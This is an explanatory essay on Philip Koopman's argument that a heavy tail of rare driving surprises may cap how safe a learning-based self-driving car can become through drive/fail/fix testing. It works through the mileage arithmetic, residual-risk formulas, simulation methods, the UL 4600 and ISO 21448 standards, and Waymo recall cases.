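# Koopman's heavy-tail safety ceiling: why finding and fixing failures may not make a learning-based system safe

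## Why road testing misses rare dangers

The heavy tail safety ceiling is the argument that developers may never make a self-driving car acceptably safe by driving it and fixing each failure they find. Much of the danger may come from a very large number of situations that are each very rare. Road testing would then reveal only a few of them, and fixing those few would barely reduce the total risk.

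Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, made the argument in "The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling", a position paper for the Automated and Connected Vehicle Systems Testing Symposium in June 2018. He posted a preprint that month in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*. Koopman writes in the abstract that a heavy tail of surprises "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety through a simplistic "drive/fail/fix" process, and that cars will therefore need both to cope with novel situations and to detect when they are in one.

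Koopman had a stake in this argument because he co-founded Edge Case Research, which sold tools for finding failures by means other than driving. If road miles cannot find enough failures, developers have a reason to buy such tools. His slides for a NASA workshop that October, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), present the argument next to two of the company's products: Switchboard, which tests the interfaces between software and hardware, and Hologram, which looks for weaknesses in perception. A year later, the simulation company Ansys signed an agreement to build Hologram into its own product (Symonds, 2019, *ANSYS and Edge Case Research combine efforts to improve edge case simulations*). The conflict of interest matters little for the arithmetic, which anyone can check. It matters more for the anecdotes, some of which come from the company's own work, and for the guess at how heavy the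 tail is. Koopman had also worked on robot safety at Carnegie Mellon for many years, and the abstract of a 2022 keynote, *Autonomous Vehicles and Software Safety Engineering*, traces that work forward to the safety standard UL 4600.

### Driving from examples

Engineers check conventional software against a written list of what it must do, but a machine-learning component has no such list. Wagner, Koopman's colleague at Edge Case Research, told Ansys (2020), "There really aren't any rules for detecting a pedestrian." Instead, developers collect examples, such as street images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and an algorithm adjusts the component until its output matches the marks. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) describe the requirements as implicit in the training data.

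A learning-based system therefore drives unreliably in conditions that its training examples don't cover. In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman imagines a car whose training data form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. A road that is still damp after rain lies between the clusters, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, and the training gives the system no basis for any response.

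This problem is most serious in perception. According to Koopman's NASA slides, ordinary software validation can handle the vehicle's controls, and planning can be made safer with a "doer/checker" design, in which a complex program proposes a manoeuvre and a much simpler, rigorously built one blocks it if it is unsafe. But the checker offers little protection if it relies on the same perception system as the planner and that system has missed a pedestrian.

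Drive/fail/fix looked like the natural way to close the gaps, because nobody can list in advance everything a car may meet on the road, but driving turns up examples. In a road test, a trained operator takes over when something goes wrong, engineers work out what the car would have done, and the recording can serve as training data for the next version. Kalra and Paddock noted in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, that developers used road tests both to evaluate their systems and to improve them. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues give the official totals for California from 2014 to 2017: 1,116,605 autonomous miles, 42 accidents and 5,328 disengagements, in which control passed from the system to the human. That is one disengagement about every 210 miles, so almost any week of driving would have turned up something to fix.

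Aerospace engineers call the same habit "fly-fix-fly". In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) grant that it has intuitive appeal, but they think it works best on a rigorously engineered system that is already nearly perfect. The self-driving cars of 2018 did not meet that standard.

Developers still use the find-and-fix loop, now with better tools. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail* describes a simulator that takes one failure and generates photo-realistic variations of it, in snow or glare or on a different road layout, so that one failure can provide training data for many related ones. A position paper from NVIDIA, *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, calls the general practice a "reactive flywheel" and argues that patching observed errors does not prevent the next, different one.

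### Surprises, edge cases and the heavy tail

A surprise is a kind of dangerous situation that neither the system's design nor its training covers. An edge case is a rare situation that needs specific design or training attention and has not yet had it. This follows the 2019 definition by Koopman, Kane and Black, in which "rare" means rare for one car but frequent enough across a full-sized fleet to be a problem. They accept the odd consequence that a situation stops being an edge case once engineers have found and handled it.

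A corner case is a combination of ordinary conditions, such as an iced-over road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in one scene. Any competent specification would include each of these conditions. The scene becomes an edge case only if the combination is rare and also upsets the system in some new way. Engineers can generate corner cases by combining the conditions they know about, but they have no such method for conditions they haven't thought of.

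By 2026 Koopman had changed his definition of an edge case. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines it as anything absent from the training data or under-represented in it, however common it may be in the world. Shorts in winter would qualify, and so would high-visibility vests if the training drives had avoided construction sites. Koopman was answering people who excused robotaxi incidents as rare edge cases. Under his newer definition, rarity is not an excuse, because an edge case is defined by the gap in the training data. The people he was answering used the term much as the industry does. An analyst at S&P Global Mobility told Tech Brew (2026) that edge cases are "generally odd or unique examples" that one is unlikely to meet in regular driving.

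Under the new definition, as Koopman says outright, every mistake the car makes is an edge case unless an equipment defect caused it. The statement that self-driving cars fail on edge cases can therefore no longer turn out false. The definition also includes situations to which the ceiling argument does not apply. A common sight that is missing from the training data will turn up within days of driving, and drive/fail/fix is good at correcting such gaps. The ceiling argument depends on situations that are rare on the road as well as in the data, which is the 2019 sense of "edge case".

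Volvo tested its animal detection on moose in Sweden, with more success, before testing it on kangaroos in Australia. The system used the ground as its reference for distance. An object standing on flat ground appears higher in a camera image the farther away it is, but a hopping kangaroo also appears higher when it leaves the ground. In mid-air it "looks like it's further away, then it lands and it looks closer", David Pickett of Volvo Australia said in remarks that Entrepreneur reprinted. When the motoring press covered the problem in mid-2017, for instance in *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos* (Gilboy, 2017), Volvo's researchers had spent 18 months studying the animals in a nature reserve and still had no solution. In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), Koopman pointed out that a billion simulated miles would not have revealed the problem if nobody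 had put a kangaroo in the simulation. The case shows that a hidden assumption can go unnoticed through a good deal of testing in the wrong place, but it is not evidence of a heavy tail, because kangaroos are common in Australia and local testing exposed the fault.

The other well-known example comes from Koopman's own team, which found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The system had apparently not been trained in rain or construction zones, so it associated yellow with road signs rather than people. Ansys describes a similar detector that picked out pedestrians along a city street but missed a construction worker because of a neon yellow vest that human drivers would easily notice. Both accounts make the mechanism plausible, but neither includes how often the failure occurred, and both trace back to the company that sold the remedy.

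Koopman uses "heavy tail" to mean that very many kinds of surprise are each very rare but together make up much of the risk. Statisticians use the term more broadly, for distributions in which extreme values are more common than in an exponential distribution. He compares severe crashes to lottery prizes. A sample of a million Powerball tickets will almost certainly contain no grand prize, because the odds are 1 in 292 million, so anyone who learned about the lottery from that sample would miss the outcome that matters most. The comparison captures the rarity and high stakes of severe crashes, but not the vast number of different surprises that can cause them, since a lottery has only one grand prize.

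In *Coverage Driven Metrics*, Koopman offers a rule of thumb that the most common 10% of edge cases cause 90% of the problems, while the other 90%, each occurring perhaps once in ten million miles, cause the rest. Catching 90% of problems is a success for a driver-assistance feature but nowhere near enough for a car with no driver. These figures are illustrative, and nobody had measured the real distribution when the paper appeared. The NASA slide that shows the curve is titled "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)", with Koopman's own question mark.

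### The arithmetic of proving safety by driving

Suppose that a developer stops changing the car and only wants to show that it is safe enough. Kalra and Paddock worked out how far it would have to drive. In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 92 million miles. Let F be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the probability of getting through that mile without one. If the car and its surroundings stay the same and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving n miles without a death is R multiplied by itself n times. A claim made with confidence C requires that a car with failure rate F would have had only a 1 − C chance of such a clean record. Solving for the distance gives:

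n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars cause deaths no more often than human drivers, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This is roughly three times the average distance between deaths for human drivers, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. All the autonomous driving in California from 2014 to 2017 covered less than 0.5% of it.

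The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing this test, and a car twice as safe would have only about a 22% chance. A single death raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles by the same binomial reasoning. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Koopman's slides use a simpler rule, three to ten times the interval between mishaps, which is the source of the billion test miles in his worked examples.

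The 400-year figure assumes a fleet of only 100 cars. Derek Jones, who works on evidence-based software engineering, called it silly in December 2025 on a mailing list for system safety specialists. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what could justify allowing mass operation in the first place, not whether cars already in mass operation have proved safe (quoted in Chambers, 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). This distinction seems right, though it also implies that a large enough fleet can eventually answer the second question. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, added that even with more cars, every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate the miles that came before, so strictly, a developer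 who repairs the car has to start counting again.

The basic result was decades old. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained that Kalra and Paddock cite neither of the two 1993 papers that had reached the same conclusion about safety-critical software. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system whose permitted chance of failure is one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one test unit, and 114 years with 10,000.

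The other paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), examines what an observer with no prior knowledge can conclude from a period without failures. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t), which equals one half when the two periods are the same length. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand. Establishing the same chance for a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours of observation, or very strong evidence from another source. Both papers proved that watching such software run could not show that it was safe enough in any practical amount of time, even if it was, but neither proved that it is unsafe.

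### Measuring and fixing

Koopman points out in *Coverage Driven Metrics* that test miles both measure how often the car fails and expose it to whatever unusual things are on the road. The mileage results concern measuring the failure rate, which requires the system to stay unchanged. Koopman's ceiling concerns the exposure, and whether fixing the problems it reveals makes the car safer.

Both 1993 papers also look at repair. Littlewood and Strigini follow the debugging of a command-and-control system between its 40th and 130th failures. The estimated average time to the next failure rose almost fourfold, but the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testing finds the faults that often cause errors first, and the ones that remain hardly ever cause any. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. These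 rare faults form something close to a heavy tail, but in the program rather than on the road.

Butler and Finelli extrapolate the repair record of a small experimental program. On the fitted trend, each bug removed cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. Even with reductions that large, reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Koopman's argument allows for a worse case, in which every repair succeeds but removes only the small amount of risk that one rare surprise contributed.

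## The argument step by step

Koopman's safety ceiling follows if four premises hold: surprises come in very many kinds, most kinds are very rare, road testing reveals a kind only when a test car meets it, and a fix removes only the kind that prompted it.

The claim about numbers depends on where the cars operate. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that industry standards emphasise reducing the risk from hazards that engineers have identified, whereas a car with no human driver operates in an open world, where no list of hazards is complete. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black compare drive/fail/fix to removing single defects from an "essentially infinite-size pool". Two worked cases show that the argument holds even if the pool is finite.

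### Two cases, a billion miles each

In his NASA slides, Koopman supposes that a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles and that its developer tests it for a billion miles.

If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the car meets each once every 100 million miles on average, or about ten times during the test. The chance of missing a particular kind is e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000, so the developer will almost certainly find all 100. Koopman writes that, with luck, the developer then fixes all the bugs.

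If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, the car meets each kind once every 100 billion miles on average. The starting rate is still one surprise per million miles, but the test now covers only a hundredth of that 100-billion-mile distance. The developer finds about 1% of the kinds, or 995. Fixing all 995 perfectly raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

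The test team might not notice that anything was wrong. It would have met about 1,000 surprises, and only about five would have repeated an earlier kind. The team could conclude from the lack of repeats that its fixes work, and it would be right, but the car would be only 1% safer. Cutting the rate of surprises tenfold would take 230 billion miles of testing, compared with 230 million if there were only 100 kinds of surprise.

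Within each case all the kinds are equally rare, so the cases show only the effect of having many rare kinds. In a heavy-tailed distribution, some kinds are common and others are rarer and rarer, which a mixture represents more closely. Suppose 50 relatively common kinds account for half of the starting rate and 50,000 rarer kinds account for the other half. The first billion miles of testing then doubles the interval between surprises, to 2.02 million miles, but the second billion raises it only to 2.04 million. A developer would see quick early progress and then almost none, which is why "ceiling" seems apt.

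### A general formula

Standard probability extends the two cases to any mixture of kinds. What follows is an illustration and not Koopman's own derivation.

Let λᵢ be the average number of times per mile that the car meets kind i. If the meetings are independent and their rate is steady, the chance that the car has not yet met kind i after T miles is exp(−λᵢT). Every kind that it has not met still contributes λᵢ to the danger. Adding these contributions gives the residual surprise rate, which is how often, per mile, the car still meets surprises that testing has not revealed:

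R(T) = Σ λᵢ · exp(−λᵢT)

Here R is a rate, whereas in the mileage formula it was a probability. Common kinds drop out of the sum quickly, while rare kinds stay in it for a long time.

If the i-th most common kind has the rate c·i^(−α), where c is a constant and α is greater than 1, a smaller α means a heavier tail. After T miles, testing has found most of the kinds with rates above 1/T and few of those below, and R falls in proportion to T^(−(1−1/α)). Cutting R tenfold takes 100 times the miles at α = 2 and 1,000 times at α = 1.5. At α = 1.1 it takes 10^11 times the miles, so a developer who had driven a million miles would have to drive 10^17.

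In this model R never quite stops falling, so the ceiling amounts to steeply diminishing returns. The ceiling becomes a true limit if new kinds of surprise keep appearing. With 100,000 equally rare kinds, testing lowers the rate by about 1% per billion miles. If changes in vehicles, clothing and road layouts added 1% in the time it took to drive those miles, the rate would not fall at all. Koopman cites the changing world as one reason he doubts that anyone will soon solve the problem by training.

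Fixes can also create a true limit by introducing new faults, which Koopman, Kane and Black call fault reinjection. With 100,000 kinds of surprise, fixing a thousand of them removes one surprise per 100 million miles. If one of those fixes introduced a fault that appeared equally often, the fault would cancel the gain, at least until testing found it.

How bad can R be if nothing is known about the individual rates? Each term λ·exp(−λT) is largest when λ equals 1/T, and its value there is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. With N kinds, therefore:

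R(T) ≤ N / (eT)

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long term reliability growth prediction*, derived this bound for the faults in a program. It is a worst case, not a best estimate. For 100 kinds of surprise and a billion miles, it guarantees an average of at least 27 million miles between surprises. For 100,000 kinds it guarantees only 27,000 miles, which is useless for a car that already averaged a million at the start. The bound is the same for every shape of tail, so its usefulness depends on the number of kinds. Software engineers can estimate how many faults a program contains at release, but they have no comparable way to count the kinds of surprise on the road.

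But a developer can estimate R without knowing N, by counting the kinds that the car meets exactly once and dividing by the miles driven. This works because the expected number of such kinds in T miles is Σ λᵢT·exp(−λᵢT), which is T times R(T). The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. With 100,000 kinds, the car would meet about 990 of them exactly once in a billion miles, which gives the correct rate of one surprise per 1.01 million miles. With 100 kinds, the count would usually be zero.

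The method works only if the team keeps counting repeats after a fix. If a successful fix keeps later encounters with the same kind of surprise out of the log, all 100 kinds in the easier case appear only once. The estimate is then one surprise per 10 million miles, even though almost no unrevealed surprises remain. A company with careful logs could use the method to check Koopman's assumption on its own fleet.

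### How heavy is the tail?

Koopman assumed the shape of the tail. Some of the best evidence on how failure rates vary comes from ordinary software. Adams's 1984 study of faults in IBM products is the source of the 5,000-year faults that Littlewood and Strigini discuss. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, notes that it is one of the few fault studies to include usage data, which existed because IBM charged customers by machine usage.

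In nine large IBM products, about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive repair came from removing a small number of frequent defects early. For most defects found later, the typical user did better to wait until the defect caused trouble, because a fix can introduce new errors.

The rare defects caused a tenth of the downtime, so removing all the frequent ones would cut downtime only tenfold. Any further cut would have to come from the rare defects, which made up 99.7% of the total. How much the tail matters depends on its size relative to the safety target. If it holds 1% of a car's starting risk, fixing everything else could make the car ten times safer, but not a thousand times safer.

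The distribution of failure rates may also have a lighter tail than a power law with a low α. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cite earlier research suggesting that the failure rates of software faults are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Such rates span many orders of magnitude, but the extremely rare faults eventually thin out. Assuming this distribution gives a less pessimistic bound than N/(eT).

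Evidence from driving is less direct. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that one simple power law describes the random variation in how both people and automated systems drive, especially at the rare extremes. They also report that simulations often produce unrealistic collision rates, largely because they model those extremes badly. These findings support the idea that driving has long tails, but they describe variation in behaviour, so they cannot be used to estimate α for kinds of surprise.

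Rare scenes are also not always dangerous. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes the conditions that a perception network must handle as "long- and potentially even heavy-tailed", but adds that some rare cases are easy even for a network that never saw them in development. According to the paper, a "case" can be anything from a driving situation to a change in a small patch of an image, so the number of kinds of case depends on how finely one divides them. For Koopman's argument, the sensible unit is whatever a single fix covers.

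The shape of the distribution matters for drive/fail/fix, although Liu and Feng doubt that it matters at all. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), they complain that people use "long-tail challenge" without defining it, and argue that the essential difficulty is that dangerous events are rare in a very complex environment. They are right about measurement, since a rate of one surprise per million miles takes the same amount of driving to measure however many kinds contribute to it. But Koopman's two cases start from the same rate, and a billion miles of fixing nearly eliminates the surprises when there are 100 kinds and achieves almost nothing when there are 100,000.

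### How much does one fix cover?

The argument depends heavily on the premise that a fix removes only one kind. If each fix covered 1,000 related kinds, the 100,000 kinds would form 100 families, the car would meet each family once every 100 million miles, and the hopeless case would become the easy one. Even with 100 kinds per fix, a billion miles of testing would cut the rate by 63%.

Machine learning might well produce fixes this broad. A network that has learned from pictures of people in yellow vests may also recognise people in yellow raincoats, and Mobileye simulates variations of a single failure to achieve this kind of generalisation. Liu and Feng list better generalisation among their remedies. They note that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and suggest that models trained on large amounts of text and images could give a car general knowledge like a person's,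 although such models still generate false information.

Koopman agrees that people cope with situations they have never met. He describes seeing a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. Something seemed odd, so he slowed down, and then noticed that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he could not see. If he had driven between them, he would have snagged the leash. A car that could cope with unfamiliar situations in this way would be safer against kinds of surprise that no test had revealed, and the formula for R(T) leaves this possibility out. Koopman calls for the same ability in his 2018 abstract, so he is criticizing drive/fail/fix and not machine learning as such.

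A fix may also fail. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that it is hard to show that engineers have diagnosed a failure correctly, especially when the fix is retraining. Koopman's later essay cites robotaxis that kept making mistakes around school buses after an attempt to correct this through training. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, because when a single network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving, it is hard to work out which training data would change an unwanted behavior.

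Unreliable fixes add relatively little to the miles required. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of working, and the team tries again whenever that kind of failure returns, the developer needs twice the miles to reach the same residual rate, which is a small increase compared with a factor of 100 or 10^11. A kind of failure that no retraining can fix is worse, because it continues to add to the total failure rate.

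Liu and Feng give a mathematical reason why networks learn little from rare events. A network learns by using a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust its parameters. They assume that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average and only add noise. If a fraction 10^(−r) of the examples is safety-critical, a gradient estimated from all the examples has at least 10^r times the variance of one that counts only the critical examples. For events that make up one example in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large.

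The proof also assumes that critical and ordinary examples produce gradients of the same typical size, which Liu and Feng consider roughly true early in training. They write that methods for rebalancing data usually handle imbalance ratios below 1,000 in practice. A safer car makes the problem worse because it provides fewer dangerous events to learn from.

### Producing rare events in simulation

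Developers can try to produce valuable rare events instead of waiting for them. Feng, Sun and colleagues did this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They surrounded an automated car with virtual cars that mostly drove normally, and trained a network to decide when one of them should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. They trained the network only on the critical moments, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps.

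Crashes are far more frequent in this staged traffic than in normal traffic, so a raw count would make the car look much too dangerous. The researchers therefore weighted each crash by its probability in normal traffic divided by its probability in the staged traffic. This technique, called importance sampling, gives the same crash rate on average as normal traffic would.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the staged traffic raised the share of tests that ended in a crash from 1.58 × 10^(−7) to 3.21 × 10^(−3), about 20,000-fold. Estimating the true crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. The team also drove a real Lincoln on two test tracks while its software reacted to virtual traffic. On one track 156 tests were enough, and on the other 117, while normal traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

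A speed-up of this size would remove the ceiling if it applied to every kind of surprise. At a thousand times the normal rate, a billion miles of testing would reveal as many surprises as a trillion, and the developer would find nearly all of the 100,000 kinds. But the virtual cars had only 33 possible actions: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. These actions can't produce a flooded road or a kangaroo. Feng and colleagues say they covered mainly moving objects and road geometry, two of the six layers in a common way of describing driving scenarios, and that other layers, such as weather, would need more data.

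In his slides, Koopman criticizes both simulation and closed test tracks because each "only tests things you have thought of". Accelerated simulation can still find dangerous combinations of familiar actions very efficiently, so it is a good tool for corner cases.

Recordings of real traffic depend less on anyone's imagination. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) select test cases from the largest study of everyday driving to represent normal traffic and cover high-risk corner cases. But a recording contains only what the recorded cars happened to meet, so the problem of exposure returns. Koopman expects training data made by generative AI to help with some combinations of familiar things, but he bets it won't be enough.

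### Surprises that arrive together

The formula for R(T) treats encounters with surprises as independent. But surprises can be correlated, with one cause affecting many vehicles at once. The examples in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* include leap seconds, blizzards, wildfires, Halloween costumes and coordinated attacks on a security flaw. Cars in a fleet also share software, so if one handles a situation badly, the others are likely to as well.

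Correlation reduces what a developer can learn from a given number of miles. A billion miles driven between November and September include no Halloween, however many cars drive them, and a thousand cars in one blizzard provide little more than one observation of a blizzard. Correlation also distorts the estimate based on kinds of situations seen exactly once. A situation that confuses 500 cars in one night looks common in the log even though it happened only once, so the developer should count that night as one encounter.

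Correlated surprises also weaken the case for fixing problems as they appear after release. That approach depends on a new failure doing little harm before engineers can correct it, but a correlated surprise could affect a large part of the fleet the first time it appears. Koopman, Kane and Black compare correlated failures to a "zero day attack" in computer security, in which attackers exploit a flaw before its owner has a fix.

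Even independent surprises become more frequent as a fleet grows. In *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, Squair (2018) inferred from Koopman's argument that very rare events become visible when a company goes into production with many more vehicles. A larger fleet also discovers them sooner. With 100,000 kinds of surprise, a fleet that drove 100 billion miles in a year would find about 63,000 of them and, if every fix worked, cut the rate by 63%. But each discovery would come from a dangerous surprise on a public road, at an average of about 170 a day.

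## Surprises after release: UL 4600 and driverless fleets

If road testing misses most of the rare surprises, cars will meet them after release. The cars will then need to detect novel situations and cope with them, two abilities Koopman called for in 2018.

Suppose a car detects a fraction d of its surprises and safely handles a fraction h of those. If these fractions are the same for every kind of surprise, the rate of badly handled surprises falls from R to R(1 − dh), whether there are 100 kinds or 100,000. With both fractions at 90%, the rate falls about fivefold, whereas a billion miles of testing and fixing lowered it by only 1% in Koopman's harder case. A hundredfold reduction would require a dh of 99%. Developers would struggle to measure d, since a surprise the car fails to detect may leave no trace in its logs.

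### What a checker can catch

The doer/checker design gives some of this protection without needing to recognise novel situations. A learned planner proposes a path, and a small conventional program checks it against a few written conditions. If the path fails, the car falls back on a simple action such as braking. One condition might be that the car can always stop before the nearest obstacle. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with half a second's delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 43 metres to stop. The checker would therefore reject any path that left less room. Engineers can verify this rule by ordinary methods, and it holds no matter how strange the situation that misled the planner.

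But the rule relies on perception for the distance to the nearest obstacle, so it can't protect a person that perception has missed. Engineers also can't write a similar check for perception, because it has no written rules to test against.

A second type of sensor that responds to any solid object would help, but it would not reveal what the object means. Koopman and Widen give the example of yellow tape around an emergency scene. A system may correctly classify the tape as flimsy plastic that is harmless to hit, but fail to recognize that it marks a no-entry area. They report that robotaxis have dragged such tape down a street, along with fallen power lines.

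The fallback can go wrong too. In another of their cases, a vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but still hit the person. After stopping, it lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath it. A car that stops because of uncertainty can also block an emergency crew. San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 cases of robotaxi interference by August 2023.

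### Two standards for unknown hazards

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, from gaps in a car's specification or limits to its performance. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour and shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen object that this assumes developers can reduce the risk that far before release. Citing the 2018 paper, they argue that a heavy tail of hazards may make this impossible. The standard allows improvements after release, but only to a car that its developer already considers acceptably safe.

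UL 4600, whose first edition came out in 2020 and third in 2023, assumes less confidence at release. A developer must write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. At release the developer may expect the risk to be acceptable but still be quite uncertain about it. The standard therefore requires safety performance indicators and engineering feedback from the field, to catch changes in the world and unforeseen heavy-tail events. Koopman originated UL 4600, so he is comparing his own standard with a rival approach, although the difference he points to is real.

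The standards also differ in how they add up risk. According to Koopman and Widen, the car industry tends to analyse hazards one at a time and to call a vehicle safe when no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. A vehicle with a heavy tail of surprises would easily pass this test, because each kind of surprise looks negligible by itself. UL 4600 highly recommends summing the risks of the whole vehicle. But a developer can sum the risks only of hazards it knows about, so evidence about the rest has to come from the field.

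### From warning to repair

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that a crossed threshold means the claim is false, but that a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. Lagging indicators count past incidents. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, are meant to give warning before a serious loss. UL 4600 does not let developers rely on lagging indicators alone. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company may slow its cars, close an area to them or ground the fleet while engineers look for the cause. The engineers may then change the software, the training data or the safety case.

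Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) documents an example of this loop. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had long programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025 it widely deployed software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

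Field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October engineers investigated a rise in the rate of these cases and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected vehicles had received it. Waymo filed the formal recall on 10 December.

Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last update. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, said Waymo was driving about two million miles a week that October, so the fleet covered roughly 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

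The cars had already recognised the bus, so a checker with one extra rule, to stay put while the stop arm is out, could have blocked the mistake. School buses stop every school day, so when an update introduced the fault, the rate rose visibly within weeks. A kind of surprise that arises once every 100 billion miles would produce no such trend. To monitor the tail, a company needs indicators that don't depend on the cause, such as the total number of fail-safe activations, or the number of kinds of surprise that the fleet has met exactly once.

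The repair also seems to have been incomplete. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter in which Austin's school district listed 19 documented cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses and asked the company to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. Federal crash investigators at the NTSB opened an inquiry that covers incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after the fix. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

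NHTSA's query is not a finding, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. The count is also hard to interpret because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. A lower rate could still have produced more incidents after the fix. The count does show that the fix did not end the problem. NHTSA's query is supposed to determine whether the later incidents have a different cause.

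Ratiu and colleagues, three of whom worked for Volkswagen companies, anticipated troubles like these in a list of eleven challenges to using indicators. Perhaps no set of indicators is sufficient in an open world. Engineers may not identify a cause quickly or precisely enough, a warning may come too late to prevent a loss, and restricting where the cars drive may not be enough. They propose "meta-SPIs" to monitor the indicators themselves, for instance by flagging any loss that no lower-level indicator had predicted. Such a flag would expose a gap in the monitoring only after the loss, so it does not solve the problem of late warnings.

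### Roadworks, police and a power cut

In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

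Waymo vehicles entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It filed a new recall on 19 November without a remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

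Rivers puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, as does Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. An early report gave 3,871, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The reporter probably carried that figure over from the summer recall, which covered only one generation of Waymo's system.

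Roadworks are common, so these incidents do not show a heavy tail either. In the summer filing, Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise construction zones and had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The recognition failures suggest a gap in training, and the autumn incidents suggest that the summer fix did not generalise well enough. The groups of five and seven on single days also look like correlated surprises, in which several cars running the same software fail at the same closure.

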